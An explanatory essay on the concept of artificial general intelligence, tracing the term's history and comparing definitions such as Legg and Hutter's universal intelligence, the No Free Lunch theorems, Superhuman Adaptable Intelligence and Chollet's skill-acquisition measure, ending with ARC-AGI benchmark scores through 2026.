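# Artificial General Intelligence: What the Concept Means and What It Implies for the Value of Human Thinking

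## What is artificial general intelligence, and where does the idea come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the idea of a machine that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on how wide the range has to be and which people the machine has to match. The usual contrast is with narrow AI, which performs well at one kind of task, such as chess, but cannot apply that skill to other kinds. Several of the largest AI companies have made AGI their stated goal, and by September 2026 some people had publicly claimed that it had arrived.

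### Narrow and general systems

A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than anyone alive, but it does nothing except arithmetic. The first version of ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022, was bad at arithmetic and unreliable on facts, yet it would attempt a cover letter, a translation into Spanish, a short program or a question about contract law. Asking which of the two is "more intelligent" makes little sense, because how well a system does a task and how many kinds of task it can attempt are separate scales. *AGI Progress Report*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, also uses the calculator to warn that a few superhuman abilities do not make language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text and produce more of it) AGI.

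Performance is how well a system does a given task, usually compared with people. Generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do or learn. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used both to grade AI systems. Their definition of generality counts the tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level of performance, so the same system can look broad at one level and narrow at a higher one. In September 2023 they rated the leading language models as at least equal to an unskilled person on a wide range of non-physical tasks, so they classed them as "Emerging AGI". The same models reached the level of the median skilled adult on short essays and simple code but not on most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues listed them as narrow at that level.

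Morris and colleagues classify the calculator as "No AI" in this scheme. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is a clearer example of high performance without generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses it as the example of a narrow system at the "Virtuoso" level, which means the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

Generality also comes in degrees, but the scheme has only two columns for it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this in 2025 and proposed five levels, according to the compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026). They seem to be right, because a program that plays every board game is more general than one that plays only Go, but nobody would call it an AGI.

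A model is the trained mathematical core of an AI system, which turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. An agent is a system that works toward a goal over many steps, acting and then reacting to the results. A harness is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and instructions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses "compute" to mean the computing resources needed to develop and run AI systems.

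Of these, the harness makes intelligence hardest to measure, because a better harness can raise a system's score without any change to the model. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

### Where the term came from

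The goal of artificial general intelligence is about forty years older than the term. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) called for ten men to spend two months working on the conjecture that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, improve themselves and solve problems that only humans could then solve, and they thought they might make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer. Minsky was still confident in 1970, when he predicted machines that would "grease a car, play office politics" and read Shakespeare, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

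AI researchers shifted their effort from general intelligence to single problems with checkable answers, where they had more success. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, which could play chess but not draughts, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov.

The term "artificial general intelligence" appeared that same year in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about war by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud feared that new manufacturing technology and AI would set off an arms race that nobody could stabilise. He defined AGI as systems that equal or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in nearly any part of "industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be "conscious", as long as they could replace human brains in tasks such as running a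 mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

Gubrud also expected molecular manufacturing, and even more so advanced AI, to make wage labour "evaporate" as an organising principle of the world. The worry about what AGI will do to the value of human thinking is therefore as old as the term. When Burnell and colleagues quoted his definition in 2026, they omitted the words "industrial or military", which makes it seem more about minds than it was.

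Gubrud's usage did not catch on, and the term spread from a second coinage. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on attempts to build broadly capable machines. Its working title, "Real AI", was likely to annoy researchers working on narrower AI, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so" in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, while Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date it to 2001. According to both accounts, Legg came up with the phrase without knowing of Gubrud.

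Goertzel was lukewarm about the term "artificial general intelligence". He had ruled out "strong AI", partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed a rude name for Deep Blue, and partly because philosophers already used "strong AI" to mean something else. He also saw faults in the new term, writing that no real system will ever be totally general and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence is. He did like its echo of the "g factor", the general mental ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. But according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to the psychologists who had spent a century testing for it.

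Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial general intelligence*, presented the term as a name for previously unnamed work, which they distinguished by its aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), Goertzel said that at a first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, he realised how many researchers had AGI projects that they kept quiet about for fear of their reputations. A full conference followed in Memphis in 2008, and then one every year.

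Outsiders interpreted the new label differently. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that it was an attempt to return to the field's original goal after years of work on narrow problems such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research at the time, considered it "a pejorative", used to divide colleagues into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time. Her complaint has some merit, because many of the narrow projects, including game-playing, later contributed to the general ones.

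Companies then adopted the term in their missions. Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. According to an account republished by the engineering society SPE, he hesitated before saying "AGI" that August when he told a San Francisco audience he would discuss approaches to building it. That hesitation was gone within a decade. OpenAI's mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and its 2018 charter ties the term to economically valuable work.

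### What the term does not cover

A superintelligence is a machine that greatly exceeds people in virtually all cognitive domains. An AGI only has to match them, so every superintelligence would be an AGI, but not the reverse. Writers often blur this distinction. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, treats the two terms as synonyms. One of the sample definitions collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires an AGI to be better than the smartest humans at all human cognitive skills, which leaves little difference between AGI and superintelligence.

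The gap might be short-lived. Gubrud argued that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass human capability, since it would not tire, would have direct access to fast calculation, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling. But these are advantages of stamina, speed and numbers. A million tireless copies of an average accountant would upend accountancy even if none of them were better than the best human accountant. The term "superintelligence" also does not always imply generality. The philosopher Nick Bostrom allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences, which, as *AI as IA* (2025) explains, vastly outperform people in one field and have no application outside it.

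A machine could meet nearly every definition in this section without being conscious. Morris and colleagues leave consciousness out of their definition of AGI because it concerns the process inside a system, not what the system can accomplish, and because scientists have no agreed way to test for it. The sense of "strong AI" that put Goertzel off, by contrast, comes from the philosopher John Searle, who used the term for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands things.

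AGI is also distinct from AI that transforms the economy. Anthropic's mission statement, as quoted by Morris and colleagues, uses the term "transformative AI", which refers to AI's effects. For Morris and colleagues, a system counts as AGI once it has shown that it can do the tasks, even if law, ethics or custom keeps it out of every workplace. Sarma and colleagues, writing for the policy institute RAND, likewise treat capability, deployment and the transformation of society as separate stages that may come at different times. A technology can also transform an economy without being intelligent. Electricity, for example, met the conditions given in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*: it kept improving, spread through the economy and led to complementary inventions.

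### A map of the definitions

Most definitions of artificial general intelligence differ in two ways. Some are based on what a system can do, and others on what it can learn to do. They also differ in the tasks they cover, which may be anything computable (roughly, any problem that a computer program could pose), anything people can do, or anything people do for money.

The AI researcher François Chollet argues that a benchmark score measures skill, and that a developer can produce skill with enough training data without producing any general reasoning ability. Similarly, a student who has memorised ten years of past papers can score well without understanding the subject. Morris and colleagues focus instead on what a system can do, because that is easier to measure and matters more for the system's effects on the world.

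The range of tasks that AGI is expected to perform has shrunk over time. Early tests often involved a body. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the California research institute MIRI, includes the coffee test, in which a robot walks into an unfamiliar house and makes a cup of coffee. According to Mitchell, definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects, and AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

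| Over which tasks? | What it can do | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Anything computable | Legg and Hutter: achieve goals in a wide range of environments | The same measure, because the environments are new to the system |
| Anything people can do | Hendrycks and colleagues: match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Shanahan: learn as broad a range of tasks as a human; Goertzel: enrol at a university and earn a degree |
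| Anything people earn money by doing | OpenAI's charter; Nilsson's "employment test" | Gubrud comes nearest, since his systems acquire knowledge and work in industry |

The wording of Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose measure takes no account of people, comes from *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025). The columns show tendencies more than strict categories. Morris and colleagues start from performance but require the ability to learn new skills, and Burnell and colleagues count learning as one of ten faculties to test. The placement still matters, because a system that knows all of accountancy but cannot learn an unfamiliar card game does well by the definitions in the left-hand column and badly by those in the right.

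### The technocratic view

The bottom row of the table is close to an outlook much older than AI. The technocratic view treats thinking as an input to production and values it by its measurable output and cost. "Technocratic" is a descriptive label that people who reason this way do not use for themselves, and many of them would reject it. For example, an economist who calculates what a translator's hour is worth to an employer uses this measure without believing that it is the only one.

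On this view, if AGI can think better and more cheaply than people do, human thinking loses its value. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2018) reports a growing and "still controversial" concern that once AGI fully surpasses the human level, "human skills will have little or no economic value".

This inference requires more than the definition of AGI. Most definitions leave out cost, so a machine that matched a good lawyer at ten times the fee would qualify as AGI without threatening any lawyer's income. (Gubrud did consider cost, and expected computers to overtake brains "on a per-cost basis" within a few decades.) The inference also assumes that cheap machine thinking lowers the price of human thinking instead of raising demand for whatever people still add to it. The last step, from "human thinking earns little" to "human thinking is worth little", has nothing to do with machines. The 2018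 warning concerns only economic value, but someone who fully accepts the technocratic view has to take that last step, because on that view thinking has no other kind of value.

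## Can generality be defined without taking humans as the measure?

Most definitions of AGI compare machines with people. This works badly for systems with different senses, speeds and surroundings. Human tests also go out of date. Some IQ tests still include memory for digits and mental arithmetic, which are trivial for a computer. An IQ score also gives a person's place within a population, and the population of machines keeps changing. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a single scale that would fit a person, a dog, a fly or a chatbot. They informally defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then translated that definition into mathematics piece by piece.

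### Universal intelligence

In this theory, an environment is anything an agent can interact with by taking turns. The agent acts, and the environment responds with an observation and a numerical reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, but if the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Nobody explains the game to the agent, so it has to work out what to do from the rewards, much as a dog does when its trainer hands out treats.

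An agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum of its rewards across all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), for every environment μ in the set E

The letter π (pi) stands for the agent, and Υ (upsilon) is its score. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1, and μ (mu) is any one of them. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent collects in μ on average, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which gives the environment a weight of 2^(−K(μ)). Σ (sigma) means adding up the products of weight and reward for all environments in E.

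Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros is simple because a very short program can print it, whereas a long string of random digits usually requires a program about as long as the string itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.

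Some environments have to count more than others, because there are infinitely many of them and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58, but an IQ test would mark 58 as wrong. Legg and Hutter wanted agents that prefer simple explanations to do well on average, even if this reasoning sometimes fails. They imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and hands you one each time you say "yes" but, unknown to you, will shoot you if you say it in the thirteenth round. "Yes" is still the intelligent answer in that round, given what you know.

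*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor to justify how the formula weights them. Without that appeal, the formula still needs unequal weights, but there is no longer an argument for these particular ones.

Nobody can calculate a universal intelligence score exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest one for an environment means ruling out every shorter program, but some of those run forever without producing anything, and no general method can identify which ones. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011), which attempts to build a practical test, describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the true score, but no general method can determine how close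 it is. Legg and Hutter did not think this invalidated the definition. Mathematicians also have an exact definition of a random sequence, although they can only test a sequence for particular patterns.

The formula can still rank simple agents. Legg and Hutter describe a program that records which actions have led to reward after each observation, and usually repeats the best one. They rank it above Deep Blue, because Deep Blue scores very little outside chess, and chess is complex enough to have a tiny weight. At the top of the scale is AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because it would have to compute K. Legg and Hutter wondered whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for the human senses.

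### How the weights decide the ranking

Suppose only three environments existed, with complexities of one, two and three bits. Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist masters the first and does poorly in the other two, while a generalist does fairly well in all three.

| | Environment A (weight 1/2) | Environment B (weight 1/4) | Environment C (weight 1/8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
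| Specialist's reward | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.575 |
| Generalist's reward | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.525 |

The specialist wins, though the generalist would win easily, with an average of 0.6 against 0.47, if all three environments had the same weight. So universal intelligence is not quite a measure of breadth. Deep Blue does badly because its one skill is complex, but a specialist in something simple can beat an agent that copes with everything. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on the simpler ones. The figure of 100 is only an illustration, but Legg and Hutter themselves wrote that short programs contribute by far the most to the sum.

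The weights also depend on the choice of programming language, because the length of the shortest program varies between languages. A language with a built-in command for chess, for example, makes chess very simple. Legg and Hutter call the chosen language the reference machine, though strictly it is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Suppose a second language makes environment C the simplest and A the most complex, so their weights swap. The specialist's score falls to 0.275 while the generalist's stays at 0.525, and the ranking reverses although neither agent has changed.

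A program written in one language will run in another if you put a translator in front of it, so changing the language changes K by at most the translator's length. That length is fixed and negligible next to a very long program, but adding just ten bits to K reduces a weight by a factor of about a thousand. Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of language could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine was simple.

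Leike and Hutter (2015) proved how large the effect can be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They imagine an environment in which one opening move leads to "heaven", the highest reward for ever, and the other leads to "hell", no reward for ever. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight and leaves 0.1% for the usual mixture of all environments. This choice is legitimate because every environment keeps some weight. Under this weighting, an agent that happens to open with the right move scores above 0.999 and one that opens with the wrong move scores below 0.001, whatever either does later.

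AIXI must make some first move, so a reference machine that gives most weight to environments where that move leads to low reward leaves the supposedly perfect agent with a score near zero. Leike and Hutter used a related construction to show that any computable way of behaving, even doing nothing, can score as close to the maximum as you like.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such a machine is an unnatural choice, but nobody has found a good definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried rating machines by how short a program they need to simulate each other, but no stable rating exists. Another idea is to allow only machines with a short translator to and from some ordinary machine, but then somebody has to pick the ordinary machine. Limiting the translator's length might not exclude much either, because adding only ten bits to the program of every other environment cuts its weight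 to about a thousandth.

The result is a problem for universal intelligence as an objective scale, and it comes from one of the scale's two inventors. Two people who agree on the formula can still rank two agents in opposite orders if they choose different machines. In practice they would probably choose similar machines and get similar rankings, but that agreement would depend partly on their shared idea of a sensible machine.

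### No Free Lunch

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and others proved that every learning method does equally well on average across all possible problems, if each problem is given the same weight. These results, known as the No Free Lunch theorems, seem to rule out general machines.

To see why, suppose a learner sees the labels of three mushrooms, each either edible or poisonous, and has to guess the label of a fourth. There are sixteen ways to label four mushrooms. Whatever the first three labels are, two of the sixteen fit them, one in which the fourth mushroom is edible and one in which it is poisonous. If all labelings are equally likely, every guess has a 50% chance of being right, no matter how clever the learner is or how many labels it has seen.

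The theorem is correct, but it makes the very strange assumption that every possible problem has the same weight. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that, on this assumption, even after a thousand years of blue skies, the sky would be just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Almost all of the weight goes to problems that are pure noise, with no pattern that would allow a shorter description. For example, at most one in 512 strings of a given length can be described in at least ten fewer bits than the string itself. No method can learn from noise, so all methods do equally well on average.

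Real problems don't look like this. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used trained neural networks to compress the labels of many real datasets, which would be practically impossible if the labels were random. They also took networks designed for recognising images and trained them on tables of data about subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged as pictures. The networks learned from the tables even though the data had no spatial structure, and the researchers could prove that most of this success would carry over to new data. Very different real problems seem to tend towards simple patterns, so a learner that favours simple patterns can handle many of them.

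In a second version of the theorem, which does not rely on averages, every learner has some problem on which it will probably do badly and another learner would do perfectly. This rules out a machine that is good at everything conceivable. But the limit applies to people as much as to machines, and hardly anyone's definition of AGI requires such a machine.

Legg and Hutter correctly replied that the No Free Lunch theorem does not apply to universal intelligence, because their measure gives environments unequal weights. However, Lattimore and Hutter proved only that some method beats guessing when simple problems have more weight, and they called this result "extremely weak" because the guaranteed advantage is small. People have already built broadly capable learners, which is a better reason to believe that such learners are possible.

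### Are humans general?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, want to stop using humans as the measure for a different reason. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they argue that people are not general in the first place. Evolution made us good at what survival required. Walking and seeing feel easy because we are specialised for them, but engineers have found them much harder to reproduce in machines than chess, which feels hard to us. They say we call ourselves general only because we count the tasks we can do and overlook the rest.

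Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever. Carlsen loses to the best programs, and writing a program that plays much better than any person is no longer particularly hard. They argue that Carlsen is therefore good at chess only by human standards, and that humans are bad at chess.

I think this is true, but it concerns performance more than generality. Carlsen's brain did not evolve for chess, but he learned it anyway and could presumably have learned accountancy. Nineteen years earlier, Legg and Hutter used chess to make the opposite point. If the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people cannot adapt *to a high level* outside the range evolution prepared them for. Echolocation, which they mention as something animals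 do and we can't, is a better example of this than chess.

Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, had already objected to the argument in a public exchange with LeCun in December 2025. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, he said LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. In his view, brains are "extremely general" because they can in principle *learn* anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, though nobody claims that people do well in all computable environments.

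Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains have this power even in principle, but they mainly argue that it would not matter. Real brains have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They write that "we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots".

The arithmetic supports the claim that human intelligence is specialized. The number of possible rules for turning twenty yes-or-no facts into one yes-or-no answer has more than 315,000 digits. No brain or computer could store most of these rules, because nearly all of them are random tables with no pattern to learn. This is the No Free Lunch result again, and it means that every finite system is a specialist, including any we could build. If "general" means "able to handle most possible problems", nothing is general and the word is useless.

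Hassabis's version has the reverse problem, because an old laptop with unlimited memory and the right program could also compute anything computable, and nobody would call it an AGI. People differ from the laptop in how much they can learn in one lifetime without somebody else writing the program. That is a difference of degree, and both sides could probably accept it, but they would still disagree about whether to call this ability "general".

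### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. They would measure SAI by how fast a system acquires new skills. The system doesn't need to have the skills already, which they consider an advantage over definitions that require an endless checklist of abilities. They say the nearest existing idea is François Chollet's, which measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, but they object to his use of the word "general" and to human performance as a benchmark.

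Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialisation partly on the grounds that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets practically nothing. But this assumes that every task needs its own share. When tasks have structure in common, practice on one can help with another, as Goldblum and colleagues' experiments suggest. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this, but reply that tasks can also compete for a model's capacity and make it worse at each of them. They doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry would predict protein structures as well as a specialist program such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, unless it contained specialised parts.

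Specialisation may be the right way to build such systems, but that does not make generality the wrong goal. A collection of specialised parts that can together learn any useful task is general in the ordinary sense. SAI is a more demanding standard than most definitions of AGI, since it requires a system to be able to surpass people at everything they do, and then to go further.

SAI doesn't get rid of the human yardstick either. Its definition refers to humans twice, as the level to beat and as the boundary of the familiar tasks. Beyond that boundary it relies on "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave undefined. They suggest economic value or social agreement, and call the choice largely irrelevant to their argument. I think the choice matters, because learning speed can only be measured on particular tasks, and a system may learn new programming languages in minutes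 but never learn new dance steps. Somebody has to decide how much each task counts, and Legg and Hutter had the same problem with their weights.

Their criticism of Legg and Hutter also seems mistaken. They reject universal intelligence as "not feasible" because no finite system could be strong in all computable environments. But universal intelligence is a scale with no pass mark, so one system can score higher than another without being strong everywhere. They also complain that it favours ability over adaptability, but an agent that enters each environment without knowing the rules can only earn much reward by adapting.

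### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that the statement "this system is an AGI" has no definite meaning until you specify four things: the family of tasks, how often each task comes up (the task distribution), how you score performance, and what resources the system may use. Majumdar then counts a system as an AGI if it satisfies nine conditions, including breadth, transfer of learning between tasks, and robustness to small changes. Breadth means reaching a chosen score on all but a small, chosen fraction of the tasks.

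The central claim is right, although the proof is less impressive. Majumdar shows that a system can be an AGI under one distribution and not under another by using two distributions of one task each, one that the system does well and one that it does badly. Nobody would use either distribution to judge generality. Leike and Hutter's result is much stronger, because they included every computable environment and still reversed the ranking. Majumdar does not cite them, or Legg and Hutter.

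Some of Majumdar's further claims go beyond the mathematics. He writes that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its status as an AGI, but this is true only of a system already at the limit of permitted failures, as it is for any test with a pass mark. If the rules allow failure on 5% of tasks and a system fails on 1%, disqualifying it would require moving more than four percentage points of the weight onto tasks that it fails. Another theorem, on the impossibility of universal robustness, has an error in its last step, which is valid only if the rules allow no failures.

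Majumdar also argues that no computable procedure can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, which concerns programs that may run forever. Majumdar's systems have fixed limits on time and memory, so an examiner could run one until its time was up, and the theorem does not apply without further argument. Even if it did, it would only rule out a method that is right about every system. An examiner who has settled on a distribution could still draw a thousand tasks from it and estimate how often a particular system fails.

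So I would not follow Majumdar in calling predictions of when AGI will arrive "category errors". A forecast that names its tasks and its pass mark is meaningful, and one that doesn't is vague, as most forecasts are. But it is fair to demand that the tasks be named, and this limits how independent of people a definition can be. Dropping human performance as the pass mark, as Legg and Hutter did, is fairly easy. Choosing the tasks without reference to human interests is much harder, because almost every conceivable task is noise, and mathematics alone does not settle how much weight to give the rest. A definition that asks for "the tasks people do" at least makes that choice explicit.

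## Is intelligence better measured by how efficiently a system learns?

Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet thinks a measure of intelligence should take people as its reference point. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he also disagreed with most AI researchers about what to measure. They compared machines with people by their skill at chess, Go and video games. Chollet objected that developers can "buy" such skill without making a machine any more intelligent.

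### How to buy skill

Developers can make a system perform well on a task by building in knowledge of that task. If an engineer solves an IQ puzzle and writes the solution as a program, the program will get that puzzle right every time, but only the engineer used intelligence. Chollet compares such a program to the ink and paper of a written proof.

They can also use data. Imagine a program that stores millions of situations from a video game, with a good move for each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and plays that move. With enough stored situations, it could play any video game well, but it would fail if the rules changed.

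In 2019, Chollet thought neural networks were much closer to this lookup table than their scores suggested. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, which learned the battle game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. Once OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, whereas a strong human player can play a new character well on the first try.

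People often judge each other's intelligence by skill, and this usually works because anyone who plays chess well, like Carlsen, had to learn it and could learn other things too. The inference fails for a machine that acquired its chess skill in some other way. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how little experience and built-in knowledge a system needs to master a new task.

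### The formula

Chollet gave two versions of his measure. The simpler one asks only that the system become good enough at each task:

I = average over all tasks in the scope of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

The scope is the set of tasks on which you want to compare systems. For each task, θ (theta) is the skill level that counts as good enough, and ω (omega) is how much you value reaching it. C is a curriculum, one possible series of training examples, and p(C) is its probability. The sum Σ includes only the curricula after which the system reaches θ, so a system that sometimes fails scores lower.

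The fraction at the end matters most. Its three parts all refer to the shortest program that performs the task well enough. The length of that program is the Kolmogorov complexity from the previous section.

- P, for priors, is the share of that program that the system's starting state already supplies.
- E, for experience, is the relevant information in the examples that is new to the system, as a multiple of the program's length. If the system fails to absorb something, the same information counts again the next time it comes up.
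- GD, for generalisation difficulty, is the share of the program that is still missing if you have the system's starting state and the simplest behaviour that was perfect in training. Someone who has only practised driving in an empty car park faces a high GD on a motorway and a GD of zero in the same car park.

Suppose the shortest program for some task is 1,000 bits long, and three learners all reach the same score. The fast learner starts with 200 of those bits and needs 10 examples, each containing 80 bits it lacks. The slow learner starts with the same 200 bits but absorbs so little from each example that it needs 10,000 of them, and the average example still contains 40 bits it lacks. The third learner's developer built in 900 of the bits, so it needs only two examples.

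| | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner, 10 examples | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow learner, 10,000 examples | 0.2 | 400 | 0.5 | about 0.001 |
| Pre-loaded learner, 2 examples | 0.9 | 0.1 | at most 0.1 | at most 0.1 |

An ordinary benchmark would score the three equally. On Chollet's measure, the fast learner is about 400 times as intelligent as the slow one at this task. The ratio would be 1,000 if the formula counted examples, but it counts information. The pre-loaded learner needed the fewest examples but scores lower than the fast one, because its built-in knowledge both increases P and limits GD. A system that starts with nine-tenths of the answer has at most a tenth left to work out.

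At the extreme, a system that already knows the whole answer scores zero. This sounds odd when applied to people, since an accountant doing routine accounts would show no intelligence. Chollet would reply that the accountant used intelligence earlier, to learn the job, and that skill is the result of that learning. This use of the word is coherent but narrower than the everyday one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, questions whether the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to learning efficiency, though its speakers accept that learning efficiently is one way of being intelligent.

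The formula also shares two problems with Legg and Hutter's. Nobody can compute it exactly, because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity, and nobody knows how to measure how much of a task's solution a brain or a language model already contains. Somebody also has to choose the values of ω, and Chollet calls the choice of scope "entirely subjective". He offered the formula as a guide for designing tests and then designed a test himself.

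### From puzzles to games

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI), doesn't calculate the formula, but it limits experience by giving only a few examples of each task. It also limits the role of prior knowledge by using only ideas that people seem to have from infancy, such as objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. The puzzles contain no words or cultural symbols.

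In each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, from 2019, the solver sees about three pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the "before" grid into the "after" grid in each pair. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to extend a diagonal line until it bounces off a red obstacle. The solver then gets a new "before" grid and has to draw the "after" grid with the right dimensions and every cell correct. Every puzzle has a different rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help.

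ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules, which often involve several steps or treat shapes as symbols. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people need about 300 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with 30 in the first version. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs the tests and an annual competition.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, and has to work out what counts as winning, and how to win, by trying things and watching what changes. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine lessons from the earlier ones.

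The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so trying everything at random lowers it. Reasoning steps and the use of software tools don't count as actions. This is close to what Chollet wanted in 2019, when he criticised his own puzzles for being marked only right or wrong and suggested scoring solvers by how much feedback they needed.

### The scores so far

Chollet wrote in 2019 that no existing machine-learning technique seemed able to approach ARC, and for several years he was mostly right. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search. Language models did badly until companies trained them to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o3, one of these reasoning models, still scored only 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, according to the paper by Chollet and colleagues that introduced that version. By December,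 ARC Prize had measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6%.

Scores then fell to almost zero on the games in ARC-AGI-3. No leading model reached 1% at launch, and soon afterwards GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an almost perfect score in one of two test settings. Faisal (2026) reports the newest results, from 4 December, in *ARC Prize 2026*.

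| Date | System | Test | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | ARC-AGI-2 | | 3% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | $2.20 per puzzle | 37.6% |
| March 2026 | Best models at launch | ARC-AGI-3 | | under 1% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | Adapted harness | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | Standard harness | 70.3% |
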